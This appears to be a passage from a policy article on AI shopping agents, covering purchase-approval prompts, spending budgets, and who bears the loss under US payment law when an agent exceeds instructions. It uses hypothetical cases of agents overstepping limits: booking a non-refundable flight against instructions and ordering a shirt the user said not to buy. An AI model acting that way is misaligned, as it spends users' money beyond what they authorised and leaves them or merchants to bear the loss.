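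Approval is the last check before the money leaves, which matters most when it can't be recovered. Goodwin recommends that agents pause for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment method is unusual. It also considers having users review and accept the terms before every purchase, which it expects would reduce risk more but make the product less attractive.

Whether to ask for approval of each purchase should depend in good part on how often the agent buys. A household whose agent makes five purchases a week would get five prompts. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more in a session, so fatigue isn't a strong reason to avoid asking that household. Prompts would be absurd for a business agent that pays a few cents for each of 500 database searches a day. A budget of $20 a day would protect the business better.

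Wagman wants mandates to record priorities and trade-offs as well as prices, including conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". This is the most promising compromise, because it reserves prompts for decisions that are hard to undo. AP2 can already bring the user back for such a purchase. The difficulty is getting shops to supply reliable data on what is refundable.

There appear to be no public figures on how often users reject their agents' purchases, dispute them or discover errors later. ChatGPT Wallet is only three weeks old, but Link's wallet for agents has operated since April. Stripe shared data with Konrad on the growth in payments, popular categories and typical purchase sizes. Rejection rates alone wouldn't be enough, for the same reason as with coding agents. Return and dispute rates would be more useful, with separate figures for purchases that users approved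 one by one and those an agent made under a budget.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake in the United States

Imagine that a user tells an agent to book a refundable flight for under $400, and it books a non-refundable one for $380. The user can't travel on that date and wants the money back. Goodwin, which represents many financial technology companies, considers the position between users and their banks largely settled. It depends on how the agent paid:

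- *Debit card or bank account.* Regulation E applies. If a consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, the law presumes that the payment was authorised, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. The bank owes no refund.
- *Credit card.* Under Regulation Z, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can dispute goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.
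- *Business payment or wire.* Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies, as it did to Choice's stolen $440,000, so an order that passes the agreed security procedure generally binds the customer.

Users can partly protect themselves by telling the bank they have withdrawn an agent's permission, or by showing that the bank broke its own security procedure.

A credit card gives the user the best chance of a refund, but the chance is still not very good here. The airline delivered the ticket the agent ordered, so it can argue that it fulfilled the contract. When such disputes succeed, the merchant usually bears the loss instead of the bank. Goodwin expects some shoppers to claim that the goods weren't as agreed when they merely dislike the agent's choice. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the company behind the agent, but small shops seldom have the bargaining power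 to do so. They can also lose their card processing if they have too many disputes.

Wallet contracts can leave users even worse off. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 20 October, connecting an agent to Link authorises its transactions even if the user didn't intend them, unless they result from a technical failure or error by Stripe. The authorised transactions include purchases "caused by bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations" and those that differ from the user's instructions. Link's protection for US consumers against unauthorised transactions doesn't cover them. Users can ask Link for a refund, and Stripe decides each request case by case.

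Those terms cover the user's dealings with Stripe. They don't decide whether the company that made the agent owes the user anything, which is the main question US law leaves open. According to Goodwin, courts would have to apply general legal principles to each case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. A company that follows these rules should avoid Visa's fines, but the user can still sue it.

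If the user in such a case had tapped "approve" on a screen that described the $380 ticket as non-refundable, it would be hard to argue that the agent acted without permission. When OpenAI moves from per-purchase approval to spending limits, it will lose some of that evidence and face more disputes about what its agents should have understood. So, like European banks, it may have a legal reason to keep showing prompts even if users stop reading them.

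Some have proposed clearer rules. At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. She compares this with the introduction of chip cards, when whoever hadn't adopted the new technology became liable for certain counterfeit fraud. In the flight example, both approaches would probably make the agent's provider pay, since the user had asked for a refundable ticket. If the user had forgotten to ask for one, the provider would have a much better defence.

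Any such rule needs evidence of what the user said, and today that evidence is split across different companies' records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one, using access to the shop that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, and the payment service's records show a charge. Only the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy. All three sets of records can be accurate without connecting the charge to the task. A shop that required an AP2 checkout mandate would have refused the order because the user never signed one.

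The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would address part of this. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. It wouldn't expressly require the shop, the payment service and the agent's provider to link their records, so the owner of the unwanted shirt might still have to piece the records together. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.
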